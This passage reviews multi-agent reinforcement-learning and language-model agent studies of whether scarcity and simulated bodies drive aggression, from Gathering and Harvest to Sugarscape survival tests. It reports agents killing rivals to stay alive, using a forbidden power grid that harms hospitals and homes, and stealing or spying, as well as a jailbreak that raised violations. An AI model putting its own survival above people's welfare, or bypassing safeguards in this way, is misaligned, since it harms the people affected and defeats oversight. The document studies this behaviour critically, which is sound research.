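Scarcity may also have increased beam use partly by changing where the avatars stood. When apples are scarce, both avatars have reason to wait where the next ones will appear, which can bring them into each other's line of fire. One published frame shows an avatar aiming its beam at the place where apples reappear while its rival approaches. Removing a competitor also brings a greater benefit when apples are scarce. Either effect could raise the rate of beam use, so the rate alone cannot separate them.

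### Wolfpack, where the prey can be shared

Wolfpack, the second game in Leibo and colleagues' study, allows a rough comparison between rival and non-rival rewards. Two wolf avatars chase a prey avatar. The game runs on the same engine as Gathering, and the wolves see and move as the apple collectors do. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf farther away receives nothing. Within that distance the prey is non-rival, because a second wolf takes nothing from the first and increases its reward.

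In Wolfpack, the researchers varied the capture distance and the bonus for hunting together. As either increased, more wolves were present at each capture. Some pairs learned to meet before chasing the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Larger networks made the wolves more cooperative, the opposite of their effect in Gathering, because cooperation was the behaviour that required coordination in Wolfpack. Wolfpack also produced all three standard dilemmas, whereas Gathering produced mostly prisoner's dilemmas.

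The contrast suggests that similar bodies can support either fighting or teamwork, depending on whether a neighbour reduces or increases an agent's reward. But the two games differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rivalry. Prey runs away, unlike apples. Defection in Wolfpack was measured as hunting alone, which does not harm the other wolf, and the researchers report no beam use for that game. Part of the effect of capture distance may also come from the measure itself, because a larger circle will contain more wolves even if their behaviour does not change.

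Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) made a better-controlled comparison in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*. They trained one to three predators to catch a single prey in an open arena. In one condition they rewarded only the predator that made the catch, and in the other they rewarded every predator. The arena, bodies and range of speeds were the same in both. The comparison was most revealing when the predators were slower than the prey and one hunting alone rarely succeeded. Predators rewarded individually tended to chase the prey along similar paths, while among those that shared rewards, some chased and others took up blocking positions.

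This is stronger evidence than Wolfpack provides that the rivalry of a reward can change how agents with the same bodies behave towards each other. It is not evidence about aggression, because the predators could not attack one another. The equivalent test in Gathering would keep the beam and give both avatars a point whenever either collected an apple. If firing then stopped while apples remained scarce, rivalry would probably explain the original fighting.

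### Later versions of the game

Researchers have since found other ways to change how much the avatars fight without changing their bodies. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) built a version in which apples returned after 40 steps and victims after 20. They kept the apple supply fixed and trained each agent on its own reward plus a fraction of the other's. A fraction of zero produced the most selfish policy, and one half produced the cooperative one. They then blended the two to obtain policies in between.

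When these policies played each other, an agent earned more by being less cooperative, but both earned less when both did so. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, though the learning methods and settings were different. The main sign of how cooperative an agent was was how often it fired. Two studies could therefore use the same supply, bodies and weapons and still find different levels of aggression, because agents in one gave more weight to each other's rewards than agents in the other.

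Small rule details can matter too. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes a version of Gathering in which two agents could remove each other in the same step. Some learned to do this repeatedly, so that neither collected anything. The researchers treated this as an error and changed the rule. Without the change, they would have recorded a great deal of this unproductive conflict. Apples in this version also regrew faster when more apples were nearby, as in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), so its results are not directly comparable with those from the original game.

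Agents also fight over food in much larger groups. *MAgent* (2017) describes a demonstration of a separate game, also called "gathering", in which agents learned to rush to the food and then tried to kill each other when they came close. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a similar survival game, in which many agents shared limited food. They were rewarded for killing and rewarded more for eating, although killing also carried a small penalty. Agents in such a game might fight more for the killing reward than for the food, because in the payoff model, removing one of many competitors frees up very little food for the attacker.

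*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of a body by varying one part of it, vision. The agents had no programmed goal. They survived and reproduced by collecting water, energy and biomass, and their offspring inherited slightly altered neural networks. An agent that killed another could eat whatever its victim had been carrying. Populations that could see evolved better attacking behaviour than those that could not, and this difference appeared more reliably in larger worlds with more agents.

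Sight therefore appears to make agents better at fighting. It also made them better at finding food, so it may have changed how quickly food ran out and how much there was to steal. The agents without sight still had positions, took up space and could die, so the comparison is between two kinds of embodied agent, and the effect of having no body remains unknown.

### Language models that write the policies

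In 2026, researchers began using language models to write programs that play Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes one such experiment, with ten avatars and about 120 places where apples grew. Apples and victims returned after 25 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program and revised it three times using feedback on its performance. In one condition the feedback was only the average reward per avatar, and the other condition added measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

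In the published examples, the program written with the extra measures divided the map into territories, giving each avatar the squares it could reach first, and never fired. The program written with reward alone also divided the map, but its avatars always took a shot that would remove a rival directly ahead, and they chased an opponent that had already taken one hit. These examples come from representative runs, so they do not show how often each approach appeared. The models that received the extra measures also received a definition of peace in which higher scores meant less aggression, which may have made them less likely to use the beam.

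Gemini's programs harvested almost the same amount under both kinds of feedback, averaging 4.59 apples per step with the extra measures and 4.58 without them. With 120 places and a 25-step wait, the long-run maximum is about 4.8, so the avatars were collecting nearly everything that grew. Fighting could have changed who got the apples but could hardly have increased the total.

That matters because the same program controlled all ten avatars, and the models' goal was a high average reward. An apple that one avatar took from another left the average unchanged. The apples were still rival for the avatars, but the model that wrote the program had nothing to gain from the rivalry. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) makes a related point about a follow-up study, which is that when one program controls everyone, the game becomes a coordination problem and agents no longer need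 a selfish reason to cooperate.

In that follow-up, a second AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, redesigned the instructions, tools and feedback that the first model used to write programs. All four runs ended with about 2.5 apples per step, divided nearly equally among the four avatars. The successful programs again relied on territories and on anticipating where apples would reappear. This is good evidence that language models can find peaceful solutions for avatars with vulnerable bodies and a weapon, but little evidence about what they would do if each avatar had its own interests.

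*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also describes experiments in which another language model, Kimi-K2, wrote programs for opposing sides in the Coin Game, a different social dilemma in which agents move through space. Agents told to maximize their own payoff both tried to exploit their opponents and played defensively. Agents told to use deception where it helped tried to exploit their opponents most often. The results suggest that Gallego's avatars got along partly because they shared a goal, although exploiting an opponent is different from removing it from the game. OpenHarvest, the apple-picking world of Guo and colleagues, gives each language-model agent its own avatar and tells it that only its own points count. As in Gathering, firing doesn't directly change anyone's points, so any benefit has to come from what happens to the apples afterwards.

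## What happens when the agents cause the scarcity themselves?

In Gathering, a collected apple came back after a fixed delay, so the avatars could fight over the supply but not damage it. In fisheries and pastures, however, taking too much now leaves less to grow back. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues built a grid world with this property in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents harvested so well that they ran out of apples, then learned to remove one another, which allowed the apples to recover. Scarcity was therefore both a cause and a result of aggression. A researcher who adjusts for scarcity measured during play, to isolate the effect of bodies, can get a badly wrong answer.

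### An orchard that agents can destroy

Twelve avatars share an orchard. Each learns separately, using a deep Q-network of the same small size as in Gathering, and earns reward only for the apples it collects itself. Each avatar sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to each side, and can fire a beam five squares wide that removes any avatar it hits for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit doesn't change anyone's points, and the attacker loses only time. The orchard returns to its initial state after each 1,000-step episode. Later researchers often call this game Harvest.

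The chance that an apple regrows in an empty place depends on how many apples are hanging within two squares of it. The average waits in the table are calculated as if this number stays the same.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

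In an idealized patch (not one of the study's maps), ten places for apples are all close enough to count as neighbours. If five apples are hanging, each of the five empty places has a 0.1 chance of regrowing one, so the patch regrows 0.5 apples per step on average. If two are hanging, the eight empty places regrow an average of 0.08 apples per step in total. If none are hanging, nothing regrows for the rest of the episode. Avatars on identical maps can therefore have very different supplies, depending on how many apples they leave hanging.

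In the two-avatar payoff model described earlier, attacking would be worthwhile at a supply of 0.08 but not at 0.5. The model doesn't include the patch's recovery while the victim is away, which may give the attacker future apples as well as the victim's current share.

### Measuring how a group is doing

Agents in this game can become more skilled and still collect fewer apples, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures of the whole group. In the formulas, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the number of apples agent *i* collects, *N* is the number of agents, and *T* is the number of steps.

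- Efficiency is the group's total harvest per step, Σ*R*<sub>i</sub>/*T*.
- Equality is 1 − ΣΣ|*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>|/(2*N*Σ*R*<sub>i</sub>). It equals 1 if everyone collects the same amount, and 1/12 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. It is about 500 if they harvest steadily for 1,000 steps, and lower if they strip the orchard early.
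- Peace is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody gets hit, and each hit takes an agent out for 25 steps, so 40 hits in an episode lower it to about 11.

Peace differs from the beam-use rate in Gathering because missed shots don't affect it. The experimenter could also lower it by making removals longer, even if agents hit each other just as often.

### Plenty, collapse and conflict

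An agent training alone on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. It could wait because no other agent would take what it left. In the group of twelve, others could take any apples an agent left, and the group's behaviour went through three phases.

Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random, but the group's harvest was already close to the highest it ever reached. They found no benefit in tagging and quickly learned not to do it, so peace rose.

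The agents then became too good at finding apples. At the worst point, they emptied the orchard about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random.

From about episode 1,500, the harvest began to recover. Agents learned to tag a rival when very few apples remained and take the apples it would have eaten. With further training, they also tagged each other when apples were more abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their levels before the collapse. Perolat and colleagues explain that tagging reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time, which let the apples regrow.

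The agents had the same kind of body, the same beam and the same regrowth rule throughout, yet apples were scarcest before tagging became common and plentiful again afterward. The agents probably learned to fight because of scarcity, but this took hundreds of episodes, and the fighting then relieved the scarcity. Someone who compared only the average stock and the average amount of tagging in each phase might instead conclude that scarcity makes agents peaceful.

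Perolat and colleagues also trained agents that could not tag. These agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence that tagging caused much of the recovery, since more training alone did not produce it. These agents also had perfect peace scores, but only because they could not remove one another.

### Territory and walls

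In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map, where it harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the orchard. Apples were therefore plentiful where the tagging agent lived and scarce elsewhere, so an average for the whole map would describe neither area well.

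The researchers then gave every agent the beam again and changed the walls. Three maps had the same arrangement of apples but differed in how easily an agent could guard a region. One had a single entrance to each region, one had extra entrances, and one had no interior walls. Rewards were more unequal where agents could more easily keep others out, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples. The other agents eventually caught up on the basic single-entrance map, but they never did on a fourth map, where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples.

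Walls don't change an agent's body or the regrowth rule, but they change what a body can do, since one avatar can block or guard a doorway. The experiment measured the walls' effect on equality, so it doesn't establish whether easier exclusion led to more tagging or less. It could have led to less, because a well-guarded entrance might need only a few shots.

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether agents benefited individually from tagging. They mixed agents that tagged with agents that did not, in different numbers, and compared their average rewards. After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger in every mix, so every agent had a reason to tag. But the group earned most when seven agents did not tag. Some tagging helped the group by protecting the apples, but the group earned less when every agent tagged.

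### The recovery is not guaranteed

A similar experiment produced the collapse without the recovery. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten deep Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes in a version of Harvest with a beam. The average harvest peaked near 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. These agents saw only five squares in each direction and used a different network, which may have made it harder for them to aim or hold territory. Giving agents a weapon therefore does not ensure that they will use it in a way that preserves the orchard.

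Wu and Silva also gave some agents an extra reward for having a good reputation. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it take one of the last two apples in view, or fire at an agent in good standing. With this reward, the average harvest rose above 110 and agents spent less time removed from play. The agents may have fought less because firing could damage their reputation, or because there were more apples. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the reputation system changed both the consequences of firing and the supply of apples.

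*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) provides some support that removing a harvester can increase the total harvest. In a two-agent version of Harvest, agents that never stunned each other and sometimes waited for regrowth each earned about 0.3 points per step. When one agent stunned the other and harvested freely, it earned 0.9 and its victim about −0.01, so the pair's total was higher (0.89) than that of two cooperators (0.6). When both attacked and stripped the trees, they earned 0.06 each.

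These payoffs include both greed and fear, but they fail the condition that mutual cooperation must yield more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Because the defectors both stunned their rivals and harvested without restraint, it is also unclear how much of their gain came from each behaviour.

### Setting scarcity and measuring it

An experimenter can set the map and the regrowth rule before play begins, but the number of apples available later depends on how efficiently the agents harvest. A low stock can make attacking more worthwhile, and attacks remove harvesters, so the stock may rise again. An apple count taken during play therefore already reflects the aggression it is supposed to explain.

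*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows how much agents can contribute to scarcity. In its orchard, apples regrew more slowly when fewer were nearby, with a chance per step of 0.025 for at least three nearby apples, 0.005 for two and 0.001 for one. On the open map, agents that learned from their own rewards left an average of about 1 apple. Agents that learned from the whole group's rewards left about 24, and their returns were about six times as high. The experimenters had set the same supply for both groups.

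Language models can differ in the same way. In OpenHarvest, Guo and colleagues gave every team the same set of maps and hidden rules. All-Claude Opus 5.5 teams kept apples on the trees for much longer than teams of other models. When one Claude agent played with four other models, the apples ran out as quickly as they did for those models' own teams. The scarcity an agent experiences can therefore depend on its companions as well as the map.

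Adjusting for measured scarcity can mislead, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two groups of agents share a regrowing stock, and only one group has bodies. (Agents without bodies can also run down a shared stock, as in the text-based simulation GovSim.) Without attacks, the stock would average 100 units with fast regrowth and 60 with slow. Agents without bodies make 20 attacks when regrowth is fast. Slow regrowth adds 40 attacks, and having a body adds another 40. Every two attacks leave one more unit in the stock.

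| Agents | Regrowth set by experimenter | Attacks | Measured stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without bodies | Fast | 20 | 110 |
| Without bodies | Slow | 60 | 90 |
| With bodies | Fast | 60 | 130 |
| With bodies | Slow | 100 | 110 |

A researcher who compares the groups at the same regrowth setting correctly finds that bodies add 40 attacks. If the researcher matched the groups on measured stock instead, they would compare the two rows at 110 units and conclude that bodies add 80. Those rows have the same stock only because more attacks in one made up for its slower regrowth.

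The effect of scarcity is also not visible in the measured stock. Slow regrowth adds 40 attacks in both groups, but across the four rows the measured stock is uncorrelated with the number of attacks.

The error can also go in the other direction. If every two attacks destroyed a unit instead of saving one, a regression that adjusted for the measured stock would put the effect of bodies at about 27 attacks instead of 40. Something closer to this may happen when agents clash over the same places. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studied a grid where harvested squares needed time to recover. Some learners had an internal measure of trust that rose or fell with how well recent interactions had gone. Across 30 runs, these agents clashed less and left more resources on the map. More conflict therefore accompanied more depletion, whereas tagging in the mature phase of Perolat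 and colleagues' experiment accompanied recovery. The clashes were not attacks with a weapon, but the comparison shows that the direction of the relationship can vary between games.

Researchers in other fields have described this problem. *Guidance on the use of complex systems models for economic evaluations* warns that simple regression gives biased estimates when an exposure and a confounder affect each other over time. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* makes a similar point about variables that the treatment can change, since these may be mediators as well as confounders. Giving agents bodies could change the resource stock by limiting how fast they harvest, even if no agent attacked. Under VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition, a confounder must precede the exposure, so a stock measured during play does not qualify.

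*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) models a population in which heavy consumption depletes a resource, and the state of the resource changes the payoff from heavy consumption. Depending on the payoffs near depletion, the resource can settle at a stable level, collapse, or swing indefinitely between plenty and scarcity. If it swings, a researcher could find either plenty or scarcity in the same population, depending on when they measured.

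Experimenters can avoid these problems by setting supply themselves. They could deliver apples on a schedule that does not depend on how many remain in the orchard, which would test how agents respond to a given supply. Or they could keep the regrowing orchard, assign different regrowth rates at random, and compare agents by the rate they were assigned. The second design would measure the effect of the regrowth rate together with everything the agents then did to the orchard. In either case, the measured stock is worth reporting as an outcome.

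Groups that start with the same reduced supply can still face different levels of scarcity later in a test. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (2024) tested language-model agents that had a single apple tree. Agents with cooperative personalities kept the tree alive slightly longer than the others did.

### Supply in training and supply in testing

Agents can also carry habits from one level of supply to another. An agent trained to fire whenever it sees a rival will keep doing so when apples are more plentiful, unless it has learned to take the number of apples into account. An agent trained with plenty of apples may fail to attack when they run short because it never learned to aim.

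The supply of apples during training and the supply during testing are separate factors. To tell their effects apart, researchers would need to train some agents with scarce apples and others with plentiful ones, stop all learning, and test both groups at both levels. If the agents trained with scarce apples fired more than the others when apples were plentiful, the supply during testing could not explain the difference.

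Leibo and colleagues did part of this when they estimated payoffs for Gathering at different supply levels. But those payoffs do not measure how often agents trained under scarcity kept firing when apples were plentiful.

The agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiment were still learning when tagging spread to more abundant conditions, so they may have kept tagging because removing rivals protected the apples, not out of habit. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) offers better evidence that aggression can outlast the conditions that produced it. In that study, some agents trained alongside others that earned special rewards for destructive attacks. The first group never received those rewards but was still fairly aggressive when it later met unfamiliar agents. Because its training differed in the agents present, not in the supply of resources,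 this result doesn't show whether scarcity leaves an equally lasting habit.

Language models can carry habits from one trial to the next in written notes, without any change to the network. Agents in OpenHarvest wrote themselves lessons after each trial and read them in the next. The Claude teams kept their orchard alive longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents had concluded that it wasn't worth leaving apples to regrow because others would take them, and the orchard died sooner. Guo and colleagues kept the map and rules the same across all five trials. If an experimenter improved the supply halfway through, agents that kept their notes might go on harvesting as if apples were scarce, while agents with blank notes would have to learn about the orchard from scratch.

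## Do language-model agents with simulated bodies attack when resources run out?

Some language models attack when resources run out, but others with the same simulated body and the same shortage share their energy or run out of it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put pairs of agents in a world without food. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials, while agents running on five other models never attacked. Every trial combined a body, a rival resource, scarcity and the threat of death, so the results are better evidence about differences between models than about the effect of having a body.

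### Two agents and no food

The experiment takes place on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar to stay alive. Each agent sees a five-by-five area around itself. It uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and dies if it runs out. Agents normally find energy in sources on the grid, which contain 50 units each. They can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent nearby and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive. It describes killing for energy with the words "attack and kill", but milder wording gave similar results in preliminary trials.

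In the most extreme test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour immediately would roughly double that. The agents couldn't see the whole grid, so they couldn't know that searching was hopeless. In many trials they explored together until both died.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared. For the last two columns, the researchers added a sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

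| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Shared, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
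| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but they probably ran six for each model and prompt. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations for the number of shares are also consistent with six trials. If agents share in only one of *n* trials, the standard deviation is √*n* times the mean. In all three cases with a sharing rate of 16.7%, the standard deviation is about 2.45 (√6) times the mean.

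Six trials are too few to estimate an attack rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's attack rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%, and the interval for an observed rate of 50% runs from 12% to 88%. A model that never attacked in six trials could have a true attack rate as high as 46%. The difference between GPT-4o and the five models that never attacked is more certain, because those five models had about 30 trials in total.

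### What the test held fixed

The agents had the same body, shortage and means of attack whichever model controlled them. These factors are therefore not sufficient to make a language model attack. They may still have been necessary for GPT-4o's attacks, but no agent was tested without a body.

The agents' simulated bodies mattered little in this test. The agents began side by side, and one could attack another by giving its identification number, without having to chase it or take aim. Two chatbots would face almost the same choice if each had 20 credits and could use a command to delete the other and take its credits. Researchers can also threaten agents' survival without giving them bodies. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents stop operating when they use up their allowance of generated text.

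Scarcity didn't vary either, since no pair started in the same position with plenty of food. The nearest comparison is a longer simulation, which ran for 1,000 steps with up to 60 agents on a grid containing food. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked. Attacks therefore didn't require extreme scarcity, although individual agents may still have run short. Places in the population were also a rival resource, because agents could reproduce only while the population was below 60. Killing another agent could therefore make room for a descendant.

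The reward for attacking also differs: in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a killer received the energy stored in its victim, while an attacker in Gathering gains only a better chance at later apples. If nothing grew, as in Masumori and Ikegami's extreme test, the two-avatar payoff model would predict no benefit from attacking, but their agents could still gain energy by killing. Changing only that rule, so that the victim's energy was lost, would show whether the attacks depended on it.

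Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami complicates their interpretation of the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct. They told agents to collect a treasure, which in one condition lay beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o complied in only a third of those trials, as we would expect if it placed a high value on staying alive. But Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, despite having attacked in half of the trials without food. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini never attacked, yet they complied in only a third of the poison trials. The models that avoided the poison were therefore not reliably the ones that attacked. However, some models may simply have given more weight than others to the explicit instruction to collect the treasure.

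### Changing how much there is to eat

In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues (2026) varied the food supply more systematically. They placed 50 GPT-4o mini agents in another version of Sugarscape and tested six average sugar densities, from 0.5 to 3 units per cell. They ran each combination of density and grid size ten times. An agent could attack another in an adjacent cell. The loser died and the winner took all its sugar.

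Each agent also had a number that its offspring inherited with small changes, like a gene. According to the agents' prompt, a greater difference between two agents' numbers made them more aggressive towards each other, but this difference explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attack decisions.

Attacks fell from about 4–5% of decisions on the poorest maps to 2–3% on the richest. The agents' body type, the attack rule and the model stayed the same, so this is reasonable evidence that scarcity modestly increased aggression. But the researchers drew new values for eyesight and food needs in each run, and an agent could need anywhere from 0.5 to 2 units of sugar per step. A population with low needs and one unit of sugar per cell could therefore be better supplied than one with high needs and three units per cell.

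Deaths may also explain part of the trend. Young agents attacked in 5–6% of their decisions, compared with about 2% for agents that had survived more than 75 steps. Populations shrank faster on the poorer maps, so young agents probably made a larger share of the decisions there. Attacks could then be more common on poorer maps even if agents of the same age behaved the same way on every map.

Deaths can also lower attack counts under scarcity, because dead agents take no actions. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, placed 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a nine-by-nine grid with a fixed food supply and varied how much food each needed per turn. With a need of 2 units, agents made 76 attacks in one run and 85 in another. With a need of 7, they made 19. However, the group that needed 7 units survived for 20 turns and took 201 actions, while the group that needed 2 survived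 for 60 turns and took 648. Attacks fell from about 12 or 13% of actions to 9.5%, a much smaller proportional drop than in the number of attacks.

Food was scarce even in the mildest of these conditions. Eight food sources produced 3 units each per turn, or 24 in total, while the 16 agents needed 2 units each, or 32 in total. At the highest level, they needed 112. The experiment therefore compared degrees of scarcity and had no condition with enough food. Pasichnyk ran only one simulation at each level except the lowest, so even the smaller decline could be due to chance.

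In a separate run where agents could reproduce, none attacked, although each again needed only 2 units of food. Pasichnyk attributes this to agents competing for mates instead of survival. The run also used a smaller grid and a newer version of the simulation, and it let agents send messages, any of which might have contributed.

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents running on a small DeepSeek model moved around a grid, lost energy over time and could steal energy from their neighbours. Two of the conditions differed only in whether food was scarce and concentrated in patches or plentiful and evenly spread. Theft, killing and other antagonistic acts were rare across the experiments. In one recorded conflict, an agent repeatedly took energy from another, which then took some back and called it self-defence. This happened within three steps of the start, and every agent had begun with 50 units of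 energy, so hunger is an unlikely explanation.

### Harm without an attack on a competitor

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested 11 models at three levels of supply and ran each combination ten times. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four agents running on the same model each lose one unit of power per turn for 13 turns. Agents can draw power from a shared battery, transfer it to each other, or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. The prompt warns that this grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people.

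Agents have to spend a turn moving to the right room before they can draw power, so they have locations, but they cannot attack or obstruct each other. The simulation therefore includes only some aspects of embodiment, and its measure of harm doesn't capture aggression between competitors. The forbidden grid is also unlimited, so one agent's use doesn't reduce what the others can draw. Agents compete for its power only with the people who depend on it.

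Each agent started with 30 units in the plentiful condition, 15 in the middle condition and 10 in the scarce one. The shared battery started with the same amount as each agent. An agent needed 12.5 units to survive, so only the scarce condition threatened survival. Even then, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. The table shows the average number of times that four agents used the forbidden grid, for six of the models.

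| Model | Plentiful | Middle | Scarce | Agents surviving when scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Scarcity increased harmful behaviour in some models, but behaviour varied more between models than with supply. Mohammadi and Yavari found that supply had a significant effect in five of the 11 models. Agents running on o4-mini used the forbidden grid about 27 times even when they had more than twice the power they needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents almost never used it, although more than half of them died in the scarce condition.

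The design can't separate the effect of the agents' own power from that of the shared supply, because the two changed together. An agent whose power fell below 5 units also received a warning in its prompt that it was in a "personal crisis". An agent that started with 10 units and gained none would see this warning about halfway through the simulation, while one that started with 30 would never see it unless it gave power away. Some of the apparent effect of scarcity might therefore come from the warning.

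*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot living with two human characters in an isolated town. The model under test controlled the robot, while GPT-4o played the humans by default. Each character started with 15 units of food, and no more would arrive. The prompt described food as a "zero-sum game" and mentioned robbery and theft as ways to get it.

The researchers tested five models in three runs each and used a language model to detect ethical violations. None of the robots killed, injured or stole from anyone. DeepSeek R1 had the most violations, averaging 4.33 per run, but most were for spying on the other characters. The starting food, the town and the model used for the other characters stayed the same, so this part of the study did not test the effect of scarcity.

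The shortage was also less severe than it appeared. A character needed three units a day to stay full, so 15 units would last five days. The robots starved after between 1.3 and 3.3 days on average because they ate too little, leaving more than half of their food uneaten. Researchers who set a low supply should therefore check whether agents can plan well enough to use it.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the third character 100. They collected ten plans for the robot's first day from each model. DeepSeek R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 involving theft. o4-mini's contained two, both thefts, and DeepSeek V3's contained none. There was more food in total than before, 110 units instead of 45, but the robot had none. A model may therefore respond more to the robot's lack of food than to the total supply. Because the test recorded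 plans rather than actions, its results are not directly comparable with those from full simulations.

### Changing the prompt or the map

Changing a prompt's wording can affect attack rates more than changing the supply of resources. When Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They suggest that its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. With six trials per condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the effect is real, the attacks depended on how the prompt described the situation, since the agents' bodies and energy hadn't changed.

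Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with either prompt. In the results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from attacking in half of its trials to none when the prompt changed, but a sentence elsewhere in the paper describes the opposite. The same wording may therefore affect some models and not others.

Mohammadi and Yavari found a clearer effect when they added lines to the prompt telling agents that using the forbidden grid would make them feel guilty and that sharing power would make them feel connected to the group. When power was scarce, the added lines reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid from 36.0 times to 8.5, below its level of 24.7 with plentiful power and no added lines. Qwen 2.5 72B's use fell from 31.3 to 20.8, about the same as its level with plentiful power.

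Prompts can also make agents more harmful. In a later version of Survival Games, characters automatically ate if they were about to starve and still had food. Four models produced no violations with the ordinary prompt, but between 181 and 244 with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Most involved deception, manipulation, spying or an intention to cause harm, and there were no killings. In the test where the robot had no food, a prompt encouraging ethical behaviour eliminated the violations.

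The prompt is another possible confounder when researchers compare agents with and without bodies. The DECIDE-SIM prompt made survival the agents' primary goal, and the Survival Games prompt made avoiding death their top priority. A chatbot answering questions about a shared file would not normally receive such an instruction or a list of actions that included killing. Moroni and colleagues varied the genetic difference that was supposed to cause aggression, but they told all their agents about aggression. Without a group that wasn't told, we can't tell whether this information raised the overall attack rate.

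Agents with bodies also need a description of their surroundings, and its format can change how scarce food is in practice. Masumori and Ikegami gave single agents either a list of coordinates or a map drawn with text characters. Agents with coordinates collected two to three times as much energy on the same grid. In a group, agents with the drawn map might go hungry sooner and have more reason to fight, but they might also fail to notice a neighbour they could attack. Masumori and Ikegami used coordinates in all their later experiments, so they did not measure how the format affected aggression.

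### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old as of late 2026, and GPT-4o's high attack rate may not apply to its successors. OpenHarvest includes current models, but its agents cannot starve or kill each other, so it can't show how these models would behave if killing another agent were the only way to stay alive.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used models closer to the current generation in a town with more than 40 locations. Agents could punch or intimidate each other, and those that did not maintain their resources gradually lost the ability to act. The researchers ran five parallel worlds for 15 days with the same roles and rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini each controlled all the agents in one world, and a mixture of models controlled those in the fifth.

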